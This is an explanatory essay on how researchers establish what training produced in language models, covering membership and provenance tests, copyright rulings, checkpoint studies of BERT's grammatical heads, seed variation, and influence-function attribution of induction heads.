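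An imperfect match between the texts being compared matters less when the difference in their probabilities is very large. Cooper and colleagues compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, with later books by the same authors. About 68% of *The Da Vinci Code* consisted of passages to which the model gave a higher probability than to anything in the later book, after they had removed quotations of older material from the later book. When they required a probability 100,000 times higher still, the figure was 56%. A difference in publication date seems unlikely to explain that. But they found practically no memorisation of *Killer Instinct*, which was also in the training data, so a failed extraction is poor evidence that a developer did not use a text.

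### The order of the training data

Developers routinely randomise something themselves, namely the order of their training examples. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this to test whether one developer, Bob, has built his model from another's. The other developer, Alice, knows the order in which her own model met its training examples. Language models remember recent examples better than earlier ones, so if Bob started from Alice's model, his should give slightly higher probabilities to the examples that came late in her training. The test statistic is

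φ = ρ(log μ(xᵢ), tᵢ)

where μ(xᵢ) is the probability that Bob's model gives to Alice's example xᵢ, and tᵢ is the position of that example in her training. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if the probabilities always rise with the position, −1 if they always fall, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose Alice shuffled her data and Bob's model has nothing to do with her training run. Then her real order is no more likely to fit his probabilities than any other order. Four examples have 24 possible orders, so the probabilities would rise from each position to the next only one time in 24. With more examples, Alice can shuffle the positions m times and calculate φ for each shuffle. The value for the real order is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 values, so a p-value of 1% or less occurs no more than 1% of the time. The p-values are therefore exact, whatever the texts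 are about and however Bob trained his model. In practice, the researchers use the known distribution of Spearman's correlation instead of shuffling.

The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but Alice has many examples. With a million examples, a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard errors from zero and has a p-value of about 10⁻²³. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 models that other people had fine-tuned (trained further on new data). The original models came from OLMo and another open family, Pythia, and had between 1 and 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Three of those six models had become much worse at predicting ordinary text than the models they came from, so Bob may be able to escape detection by damaging his model.

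The test also revealed an apparent mistake in a training record. Pythia-2.8b-deduped, which researchers often use to study how training works, is documented as having been trained on data with duplicates removed. But the model's probabilities followed the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. The finished weights were better evidence about the training data than the developer's label in this case, but only because the developer had published the order of both datasets. A developer who wants to keep most of its data secret could disclose only part of the order, such as that of the Wikipedia articles, and let an auditor run the test on those.

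A small p-value shows that Bob's model depends on Alice's training run. He probably started from her weights, but the test only rules out independence. A developer who trained a new model on Alice's published data in her published order would also get a small p-value. The result doesn't explain any particular behaviour either. If the test linked the chat model with the lighthouse habit to a public model, the habit could have come from the public model, from the reward that the engineer suspects, or from the sailing novels.

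Other recent tests look for similar answers instead of a shared training order, which makes them easier to use on a closed model but harder to interpret. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can resemble each other more than a model resembles its own descendant. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares two models' responses to 250 prompts and subtracts the similarity between their responses to different prompts. This removes any general resemblance in style, but two unrelated models may still agree because both answer correctly, for example when asked for the capital of France. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether some candidates are closer to the suspect model than others, but the closest candidate may not be the source. *Stemma* (2026) assumes that the suspect's owner has not altered the model or its interface to evade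 the test. The training-order test needs no such assumption to limit false accusations, although evasion could make it miss a real connection.

### What survives fine-tuning

Traces of earlier training can largely survive fine-tuning. Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through the developer's full sequence of later stages, including reinforcement learning, and 89% of the average effect of inserting a document remained. The traces did fade during the earlier stage, where documents inserted in roughly the first sixth had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end. Fine-tuning also changed which documents carried the trace, so the effect on a given pair before fine-tuning only modestly predicted the effect afterwards. Evidence about a collection therefore lasts better than evidence about any one document in it.

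Texts used in fine-tuning are not much easier to identify than other training texts. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that standard methods ranked a fine-tuning text above one not used in fine-tuning 49% to 59% of the time. Shi and colleagues found that the kind of text mattered more than the stage of training, and that curated mathematics problems were the easiest to detect.

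A reward is harder to test for than a text, because there is no loss to measure. But a developer could adapt the planted-number test by drawing one word at random from a list of 1,000 before training and giving answers that contain it a small bonus. If the bonus had no effect, the chance that the finished model would overuse that word more than any other on the list would be at most one in 1,000. Such overuse would therefore be evidence about a cause of the model's behaviour as well as about its training history. It would show that bonuses of that size can create verbal habits, which would make the engineer's explanation of the lighthouses more plausible, but it would not show that her suspected reward created the lighthouse habit.

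### Evidence of training in court

Courts have seldom had to rely on these tests so far. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US court had documents and the company's own admissions about its use of books, and did not consider any technical analysis of the model. The Munich Regional Court came closer in November 2025, when it ruled for GEMA in a suit against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court held that the lyrics in the model's output were too long and complex for coincidence. Verbatim extraction tests use the same reasoning, but the court had no calculated false positive rate. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, and the court used the output to decide what the finished model contained. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese,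 2025) explains that the court treated memorisation in the model as a form of copying. In the US case *Kadrey v. Meta*, memorisation mattered only as evidence of harm to the market for the books, and Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) notes that the court found little proof that the model repeated them.

Disputes about the quality of the evidence have become more common. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticises a paper that reported models reproducing up to 90% of some books. The paper counted matches as short as five words, whereas the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Its prompts also contained detailed plot summaries, and for each book the model generated around a hundred times as much text as the book contains. Cooper published the criticism because current and prospective plaintiffs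 wanted to cite the paper. Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026) reports that defendants in a California copyright case objected in July 2026 to a witness who had asked ChatGPT whether a model had memorised certain works. ChatGPT's answer is weak evidence unless somebody has checked how often it gives the same answer about works that were not in the training data.

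A bill in France would shift the burden of proof to developers. A court would presume that a developer had used a protected work if some indication "makes such use plausible", according to the text quoted by Music Business Worldwide. Authors would therefore need less evidence for a claim about training than a court normally requires from a claimant. Dreyfus' *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026) attributes the rule to the fact that authors can rarely see the training data. On that reasoning, a developer that opened its records to authors would remove much of the case for the lower standard. The Senate adopted the bill in April 2026, but the National Assembly's group presidents left it off a June agenda, according to ActuIA's *Darcos Bill Dismissed in the Assembly*.

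## Checkpoints and repeated training runs

A developer can save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, which give better evidence about that training than any test on the finished weights. The Pythia suite includes 154 checkpoints of each model, the first saved before any training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes nine more training runs for each of five smaller Pythia models. Each model's runs differ only in the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and how the training text is divided into batches. Anyone can now examine 50 runs, including the originals, and about 7,000 new checkpoints.

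### Saphra's criticism

Naomi Saphra's essay in The Gradient argues that researchers who look only at the final checkpoint find it hard to tell a pleasing story from a useful analysis. For example, a language model's activations for two words tend to be more alike when the words are closely linked in the grammar of the sentence. The model may be building sentences out of nested phrases, or it may only have learned that words like "football" and "match" often occur together. Saphra thinks the order of learning supports the first explanation for some models, since they learn local patterns first and learn long-distance relations more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases. She accepts that simple claims, such as the claim that a neuron becomes active when a text has a certain property, need no evidence from training.

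In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra describes what better evidence would look like. The tawny-flanked prinia is an African bird whose eggs have markings unique to each female. European scientists thought the markings were camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested that they help the bird tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. Later evidence supported Swynnerton, and Saphra sorts that evidence by two questions.

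Evidence can be classified in two ways. The first is by whether it is observational (two things occur together), correlational (they vary together across a population) or causal (changing one changes the other). The second is by whether it comes from the finished product or from its development. The cuckoo finch's favourite hosts have more individual markings than other birds, which is a correlation among finished products. Birds that spread to islands without parasites like the cuckoo finch gradually lose their markings, which Saphra counts as causal evidence from development. An island may differ from the mainland in other ways, whereas a researcher who retrains a model can keep almost everything else the same.

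Saphra applies the grid to attention heads that follow grammatical relations:

| | Finished model | Development |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Some heads focus on grammatically related words | The heads appear just before grammatical ability improves |
| Correlational | No correlation across 25 models | No example given |
| Causal | Pruning these heads does more damage than pruning others | Suppressing the heads in training lowers grammar scores |

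### Attention heads that follow grammar

BERT is a language model that learns by predicting hidden words in a text. If "nests" is hidden in "The bird builds ugly nests", the words "builds" and "ugly" are good clues. In 2019 Clark and colleagues found that some of BERT's attention heads specialise in such relations. One head mostly links verbs to their objects, and another links them to their subjects. In the same year Voita and colleagues reported that permanently removing, or pruning, heads of this kind hurt a model more than pruning others.

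In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues doubted that this was enough to show that the heads matter for grammar. They measured the structure by taking the best head for each grammatical relation and counting how often it pointed to the right word. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of a thousand sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher score, so guessing would be right half the time.

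Other researchers had already trained 25 copies of BERT from different seeds. If the heads produce grammatical ability, models with more of the structure might be expected to do better on the grammar test. Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation among these models between the structure and either the grammar scores or the loss. Saphra replies that the models may have differed too little in structure for a correlation to show. Also, with only 25 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.4 to be significant at the 5% level. The paper gives R² values of −2,821 and −317, which can't be squares of a correlation, so they don't indicate how strong a correlation the analysis could have missed.

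Chen and colleagues then trained BERT themselves from three seeds and examined the checkpoints. In every run the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The structure measure shot up at the start of this drop and levelled off, and the grammar scores jumped immediately afterwards. To date each jump, they looked for the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the score and Δ a fixed number of steps. This is the point at which the curve bends upwards most sharply. Every curve has such a point, even a nearly smooth one, so the evidence lies in the size of the bend and in its return at the same stage in all three runs. The jumps also remained when the researchers replaced pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones. Still, anything else that changed in the model around step 20,000 would fit the same timing.

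### Retraining without the structure

To find out whether the heads were responsible, Chen and colleagues changed the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative λ rewards it. They trained three models under each condition, with these average results after 100,000 steps:

| Structure | Loss | Grammar score |
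|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the structure lowered the grammar test score by seven points, a statistically significant difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical capabilities. That is too strong for most of what the test measures, because the suppressed models still scored 17 points above chance, compared with 24 for the ordinary ones. The researchers also acknowledge that a model eventually develops other ways to represent some of these capabilities. Promoting the structure made grammatical ability appear earlier but did not raise the score at 100,000 steps.

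The penalty may also have had effects beyond removing the structure. To choose between "sing" and "sings", a model needs information about the verb's subject, and the penalty discourages attention between the two words. A suppressed model might therefore do badly because the penalty interferes with this attention, not because the model missed a stage of development. The runs in which the researchers lifted the penalty partway through help to separate these explanations. Models developed the structure quickly when the researchers lifted the penalty after 3,000 steps, but never showed the sudden rise when they lifted it much later, so the early suppression had a lasting effect.

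When the researchers changed the point in training at which the structure appeared, the jump in grammar scores still came after it. They concede that the jump could be caused by something closely associated with the structure rather than by the structure itself.

The timing of a change can matter as much as the change itself. The suppressed models had their own early drop in loss at around step 6,000, apparently because they were learning to use more distant words. Lifting the penalty during that drop produced the worst models on every measure. The slight advantage from 3,000 steps of suppression disappeared in longer runs.

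Later work supports the effect on grammar in another type of model. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) used the same kind of penalty on small GPT-2 models, which predict the next word, and BLiMP scores fell again. They mainly studied how well a model's predictions match the time people take to read each word. Across models of different sizes and training settings, the match was best around when the specialised heads appeared, in three of four collections of reading data. This correlation across the development of many models is the kind of evidence missing from Saphra's grid, though it concerns reading times and not grammar.

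Aoyama and Wilcox found that suppressing the grammatical heads during training generally improved the final match with human readers. But when they switched off single heads in trained models, they found no link between a head's specialisation and its effect on the match that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. They suggest that the heads' appearance changes how the model learns afterwards, which an experiment on single heads would not detect. Their retrained models had only two layers, and they suspect that the suppression was incomplete.

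The spike at 20,000 steps may depend on the amount of text as well as the number of updates, because both grow together in ordinary training. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) separated the two by training small BERT models on fixed datasets of different sizes, with five runs for each size. They compared the models at their best checkpoints and found that the grammatical heads emerged sharply over a certain range of dataset sizes. For a simplified model of attention, they also derived a threshold in the ratio of training examples to the number of dimensions used to represent each token, below which more training on the same examples would not produce specialised heads.

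### Following components through checkpoints

In her Quanta Magazine interview, Saphra says that if a structure is responsible for an ability, one might expect the two to arise at the same time. This is a reasonable guide for BERT, but researchers who follow it can identify the wrong component.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia models choose the right verb in phrases like "The keys to the cabinet are". At each checkpoint they replaced an attention head's output with its average to see whether the model still preferred the right verb. They also swapped in the head's output from the matching singular or plural sentence to see whether the preference reversed. The Pythia model with a billion weights got 99% of the test pairs right by step 2,000 and about 95% at the end of training (step 143,000). Early on, two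 heads in layer 15 carried almost all the information about whether the subject was plural. By step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so.

Someone who examined only the finished model would choose the head in layer 13 and might wrongly assume that the model had acquired the ability through it. The heads in layer 15 arose with the ability, but choosing them for that reason would be wrong about the finished model. The same turnover occurred in ten smaller Pythia models with different seeds, none of which had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. BERT's heads may have changed roles too. The structure measure uses whichever head does best, so it could stay level while one head replaced another. Yao and colleagues studied one grammatical task in English, and they do not know why the heads change.

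Tracking smaller parts is harder, because a neuron or direction may play different roles at different checkpoints. Two groups have dealt with this by using a crosscoder, a separate network that learns to describe the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied crosscoders to sets of two or three checkpoints from models with about a billion weights in three families. They estimated how much the model's choice of verb would suffer at each checkpoint if a feature were absent, and then calculated

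share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / (sum of |effect| over all the checkpoints)

One feature in Pythia responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students". Its shares were 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 after one billion, four billion and 286 billion tokens of training. A share doesn't measure absolute size, so a feature that has little effect at any checkpoint can still have a share near 1. Bayazit and colleagues reduce this problem by examining only the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint.

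Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, studied 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Most features began to form around step 1,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 and was based on an AI model's complexity scores for 100 features. On the verb task, three features were each the most influential at different points in training, much like the heads that Yao and colleagues followed.

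Around step 1,000, most features shifted to a direction nearly perpendicular to their old one. The crosscoder treats the old and new directions as one feature because they respond to the same inputs, so the feature's continuity is partly an assumption of the method. Ge and colleagues add that the method needs more compute as the number of checkpoints grows, which limits how finely they can follow a change.

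Switching off a feature at step 4,000 can show what it did at that step, but not whether later features depended on it. Finding that out requires suppressing the feature and continuing training, as Chen and colleagues did with the heads.

### How much varies with the seed

A single rerun with one deliberate change may differ from the original because of that change or because of chance. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models of the same size usually went through the same phases of learning and reached similar accuracy whatever the seed. But the models agreed only moderately on individual questions, with a κ of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a test with four equally common answers, two models with this κ would give the same answer to about 63% of the questions. Two of the ten largest models also had sudden rises in loss and ended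 up with unusually low scores.

If a behaviour develops in one run out of five, it will appear in none of three reruns about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Three seeds per condition, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, are therefore enough to detect a large, consistent effect but not a rare one.

The same change can also have a stable effect on one outcome and an unstable effect on another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes models trained on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text. In three pairs of runs with matched seeds, the bracket training raised the average score on a group of tasks by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while models without the bracket training differed from one another by as much as 1.6 points. A single pair of runs could therefore have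 shown either a benefit for grammar or a slight harm.

Training reruns that look alike overall may still differ in ways that are hard to explain. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), four models trained from different seeds developed very similar large-scale structure, but the researchers did not know what caused the remaining differences.

### Smaller reruns

Few developers would retrain a large model from scratch to test one explanation, so most reruns use smaller models, less data or both. Van der Wal and colleagues found that linguistic information developed along similar paths in models with 14 million to 410 million weights, which supports predictions across a thirtyfold difference in size. But a model with a trillion weights is more than 2,000 times larger than the largest model they studied.

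Some effects do change with scale. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models that differed only in their seed. The predictions grew closer early in training and then moved apart. They later came closer again only in the larger models. Reruns of a small model may therefore exaggerate how much of a large model's behaviour is due to chance.

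A rerun on a tenth of the text may not produce a structure that appears only above some threshold of data, as the grammatical heads did for Catteau and colleagues. The engineer might then conclude that the reward does not cause lighthouses, when it does, but only in a model trained on enough text.

### What caused the outcome of one run

Even many full-size reruns directly support only a general causal claim. Smoking causes lung cancer in general, but a particular smoker with lung cancer might have developed it anyway. Chen and colleagues did not have BERT's original training data, so they used a more recent copy of Wikipedia, and they changed the length of the training passages. Their experiments show what tends to happen in models like BERT, but they do not establish what happened in the model that Clark and colleagues examined.

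In simple cases, we can calculate the gap between general and particular claims. Suppose 90% of runs with the suspected reward develop the lighthouse habit, and 30% of runs without it do. If 100 seeds are each run both ways, the habit appears for 90 of them with the reward and for 30 without it. Only ten seeds fail to develop the habit with the reward, so at least 20 of the 30 that develop it without the reward also develop it with the reward. Of the 90 models that have both the reward and the habit, between 20 and 30 would therefore have had the habit anyway. If the original model was a typical run, the probability that the reward made the difference is between 60/90 and 70/90, or 67% to 78%.

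If the rates were 100% and 80%, the reward would still be a general cause of the habit. But the probability that it made the difference in the original model would be only 20%.

Backup causes complicate this further. Suppose the developer trained the model on sailing novels after the stage with the reward, and the novels would have produced the habit if the reward had not already done so. A rerun without the reward would still produce the habit, so the engineer's claim that the model would have mentioned lighthouses less without the reward would be false, even though the reward did produce the habit. A developer who wants to prevent the habit needs the result of the rerun, because it shows that removing the reward is not enough. Someone who wants to know how this model acquired the habit should look at the checkpoint between the two stages, which would already mention lighthouses.

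The suppressed BERT models may have learned some grammar through a backup of this kind. If so, the seven-point loss understates how much the heads contributed in ordinary training.

Checkpoints can also bring a rerun closer to the original. The engineer can start from a copy of the model saved just before the reward was introduced, rather than from random weights, and train several branches with the reward and several without it. All the branches share the model's history up to that point, so differences in starting weights or early data cannot explain the result. If the habit appears in nearly every branch with the reward and in none of the others, she has strong evidence about her own model as well as about models of its kind. The original run might still have been an exception, but its later checkpoints would show whether the habit grew as it did in the branches. If the developer has deleted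 the checkpoint from before the reward, she has to rerun the earlier training too, and her branches will start from a different model.

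## Estimating which training examples produced a component

Branching from a checkpoint can test a proposed cause, but it is much less useful for finding one, because no developer can rerun training for every novel, forum post and scored answer that might be the source of a model's lighthouses. Data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour, or to one of its components, without rerunning training for each one. The second engineer could use it to look for the examples that produced the direction he found. His result would be a historical claim about a component, so he would need both kinds of evidence to support it.

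### Influence functions

The best-known method comes from statistics. An influence function estimates how much some measured quantity would change if one training example counted slightly more in training. Let w be the trained weights, L(z, w) the loss on an example z, and f(w) the quantity of interest, such as the strength of a component. Then

influence of z on f = −∇f(w)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, w)

Extra weight on z pushes the model against ∇L(z, w), the gradient of the loss on z, as in an ordinary training update. The Hessian, H, is a table of numbers describing how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push into a change in the model's weights, which is larger in directions where the loss is flatter. The first term, ∇f(w), is the direction in which f rises fastest, and the ᵀ means we multiply its entries by the matching entries of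 that change and add the products. A positive result means extra weight on z would raise f.

The formula follows from assuming that training finds the lowest point of the loss, where the gradient is zero. Increasing the weight on example z by ε adds ε∇L(z, w) to the gradient, so the parameters w have to move by about −εH⁻¹∇L(z, w) to bring the gradient back to zero.

If we train the earlier one-weight model, with the loss ½(w − x)², on the numbers 1, 2 and 6, the average loss is lowest at their mean, so w is 3. Let f be w itself, so ∇f is 1. The curvature H is also 1. For the example 6, ∇L is 3 − 6 = −3, and the influence is −1 × 1 × (−3) = 3. If we give this example an extra weight of 0.01, the formula predicts w will rise to 3.03. The exact answer is 3.0297.

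The formula is less accurate if we remove the example altogether, because losing one example out of three is a large change. Each example makes up a third of the average, so removal changes its weight by −1/3. The formula then predicts a w of 2, but the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. If the training set had a hundred copies of each number, removing a single 6 would give a prediction of 2.99 and a true value of 2.98997.

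### A small change near the final weights

Large networks don't fit the formula's assumptions well. Their loss has many low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. H usually has no inverse or an unstable one, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, so researchers add a constant, called damping, to the curvature. H is also too big to compute (about 200 trillion entries for a model with 14 million weights), so practical methods approximate it layer by layer.

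In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) compared influence estimates with the results of removing an example and retraining, and split the disagreement into five parts. Three accounted for most of it. The first arises because retraining starts from random weights, whereas the formula describes a move away from the trained ones. The second comes from damping, which penalises large moves. The third arises because a model that had not finished training would have changed with more steps even if no example had been removed. The other two, errors from the linear approximation and from solving the equations, were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

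Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate how the model would change if it had to fit the example less well while keeping its weights and its other predictions close to what they are now. This estimate may be good enough for finding mislabelled data, but the first engineer's claim is about what would have happened in a different training run.

The formula also does not account for the path training took. It uses slopes and curvature at one set of weights, so it gives identical examples from the first and last hours of training the same score. In Dixit and colleagues' one-weight model, where the first training value decided which of two low points the weight reached, an influence function computed at one low point would contain no information about the other. The formula also assigns an influence to text the developer never used, because any text has a loss and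 a gradient. A high score is therefore no evidence that the text was in the training data.

### How well the estimates predict retraining

One way to check a method is to remove many random subsets of the training data, retrain without each, and compare the predicted losses with the actual ones. The rank correlation between them is called the linear datamodeling score. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed 1% of the data at a time. The best existing methods scored 0.25 for a small image classifier and did no better than guessing for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model.

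Their own method scored 0.96 and 0.97 on the same tests. It does follow the path of training. Starting from the last update and working back to the first, it calculates

effect of z = Σₜ (effect of z on update t) × (effect of update t on the finished model's f)

where the sum runs over all the training steps. Ilyas and Engstrom also hold the starting weights and the order of the data fixed, so the result concerns one particular model instead of the average model that the same procedure would produce.

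This method comes much closer to what the first engineer wants, but each measured quantity takes three to five times as much computation as the original training. The predictions get worse as the removed share grows towards 20%, because the method still assumes that effects add up linearly. It also requires small changes in the data to have smooth effects, which is not true of many standard training procedures. Ilyas and Engstrom can often fix this by starting the calculation a few hundred steps into training, but then it doesn't measure the effect of data used before that point.

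In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed to explain many predictions by running the calculation on well-chosen mixtures of them. They tested this on models with up to 92 million weights. A single habit would need only one calculation, since f could be the average probability of "lighthouse" over a set of prompts. However, only someone with the complete training record could run it.

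Influence functions that need less compute can still be useful for picking out groups of examples. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed sentences with a certain property from a training set and checked that a model trained without them failed test questions that the full model got right. They then looked for those sentences among the ten that an influence function ranked highest. For phrases like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the property. The figure was at most 35% for facts, such as which country a city is in. It was about 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", although an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time.

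Some of these misses may not be mistakes. A model could learn something about "himself" from a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee", which Sindlinger and colleagues count as indirectly relevant. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested such sentences by retraining. For each of 15 points of grammar, they set aside the sentences that showed it directly and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the data. They repeated this with five models that had different starting weights. Accuracy always fell more than when they removed random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences chosen for one point of grammar had little effect on the others, so the method had not simply found generally useful sentences.

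These results are compatible with the poor correlations that Ilyas and Engstrom report. An estimate can be nearly useless for predicting the effect of a random 1% of the data and still be right often enough that the 60,000 examples it ranks highest matter as a group. But it took retraining to establish that they matter, and Dai and colleagues say that an influence score does not directly predict what retraining would do.

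### Induction heads

Researchers have applied the method most thoroughly to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a story has mentioned "Skerry Point" and the word "Skerry" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "Point". It depends on a previous-token head, an attention head in an earlier layer that records at each position the token before it. The induction head attends to a position where the recorded token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. In the example, the token recorded at "Point" is "Skerry", so the induction head copies "Point".

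To measure this, researchers give the model a random sequence of tokens twice. The sequence is random so that the model can't have learned it in training. During the repeat, they record how much of its attention the head gives to the token that followed the current one the first time. The average is the head's prefix-matching score, which runs from 0 to 1.

Induction heads usually form during a short stretch of training in which the loss also drops sharply. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues suggested that these heads underlie much of in-context learning, a model's ability to improve its predictions using earlier text in its context, for example by working out a task from a few examples in the prompt.

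### From a head to its training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads back to the training data in three stages. They first used the prefix-matching score to find a head and the period in which it formed. They then calculated the influence of every training sample from that period on the head:

influence of z on the head = −∇ₕL(z)ᵀ Hₕ⁻¹ ∇ₕf

The subscript h means that slopes and curvature are computed only over the head's own weights. The function f measures how strongly the head promotes the correct next token on artificial repeated sequences. Finally, the researchers retrained the model with the most influential samples removed or repeated.

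Restricting the calculation to one head greatly reduces the computation needed, but leaves out indirect routes. A training sample that helped build the previous-token head would also help the induction head that depends on it, and the formula would not count this effect. Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge the omission and argue that adding up the effects along every route would make the results too noisy to interpret.

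The researchers retrained the four smallest Pythia models, which have 14 million to 160 million weights, with the original data order and settings. In the smallest model, the head formed between steps 1,000 and 1,999, and they selected the 100,000 most influential of the 1,024,000 samples in that period. They describe the selected samples as at most 10% of the total, though for the largest model the 100,000 repeated samples were about 12% of the shorter period they analysed. They removed samples by cancelling each one's contribution to the update, and repeated samples by inserting extra copies at a chosen step. In control runs, they did the same to randomly chosen samples.

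Removing the influential samples delayed or weakened the head's emergence, and repeating them sped it up. The random changes had almost no effect. The results were similar for previous-token heads. This is good evidence that the samples ranked as influential do affect how fast the heads form, and it is stronger evidence than the influence scores alone.

Many of the top samples were highly repetitive, including XML files, LaTeX, database entries and nonsense strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". To check whether a simple search for repetition would have worked as well, the researchers built another control from samples with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, matched for subject area and other properties. The influential samples still had a larger effect. Samples selected for one induction head also strengthened or weakened other induction heads, so they seem to promote the copying mechanism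 in general.

For two larger models, OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B, the researchers calculated influence and read the top samples, which included lists of months, repeated templates and fragments of web code. This shows that the calculation is feasible for a model with seven billion weights. The samples looked plausible, but they aren't evidence of an effect on the heads, because anyone would expect to see repetitive text and the researchers did not retrain the models without it.

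### Necessary, sufficient, or early

Chen, Luo and Pan write that the deletions confirm the samples are necessary for the head to develop, and that the repetitions demonstrate the samples are sufficient. But they also report that the head eventually reached a similar score in all the runs, including those with the samples deleted, so the samples were at most necessary for the head to form as early as it did.

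The evidence for sufficiency is no stronger. The runs with repeated samples also contained all the ordinary data, which was enough on its own to produce the head. Showing that the influential samples were sufficient would require training a model on them and little else. The researchers found that the head kept developing when they cancelled a random 95% of the samples in the period, and they conclude that its formation is a "collective property" of the training data. That description fits their results much better than "necessary" does.

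If an engineer removes the most influential sailing passages, the lighthouse habit might appear 500 steps late. The passages will seem to have caused the habit if she compares the new model with the original during the delay, but removing them will seem to have made no difference if she compares the finished models. Both observations are correct, but only the comparison of finished models is relevant to whether the developer can get rid of the habit by dropping those passages.

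The convergence also does not show that repetition in general is unimportant. The researchers removed particular samples during one period and found similar samples spread evenly through training, so the remaining data could have taught the head the same thing a little later. In the largest model, other heads also changed roles. One head's score fell by 0.26 while others grew stronger, so measuring a single head may give a misleading picture of how much the model can copy.

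Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, came closer to removing all the training signal for copying. They trained a model with a billion weights and left out of the loss the 31.7% of tokens that it could have predicted by copying from an earlier matching pair. The repetitions stayed in the model's input, but learning to copy them did much less to reduce the loss. Only one head's prefix-matching score ever exceeded 80%, compared with 12 heads in ordinary training. Pressure to predict repeated text therefore seems to matter a great deal for induction heads, even though no particular tenth of the samples is necessary.

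### Does the head cause in-context learning?

Chen, Luo and Pan also measured in-context learning in their retrained models. It got worse when they held back the induction heads and improved when they strengthened them. They call this direct causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning.

However, the researchers changed the data, not the heads directly. The repetitive samples could have strengthened the heads, which then improved in-context learning. They could also have taught the model to use context in some other way while strengthening the heads as a side effect. Either way, head strength and in-context learning would rise and fall together. The random controls can't separate these explanations, because random samples affect neither. The researchers concede that hidden common causes remain possible, which is hard to reconcile with calling the evidence direct.

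Their measure of in-context learning causes a further problem. It is

score = (loss on token 500) − (average loss on the first 50 tokens)

and a more negative score means that the model gains more from the text it has already read. An encyclopaedia article repeats names and phrases, so by token 500 a model can predict many words simply by copying. Better copying would improve this score even if the model were no better at learning a task from examples.

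Şahin and colleagues tested the two abilities separately. They used 34 tasks that require an answer from outside the prompt, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one can appear among the examples by chance, and they therefore also ran a version that excluded it.

| | Ordinary training | Copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
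| Repeating random sequences, at step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| 34 tasks, with the answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

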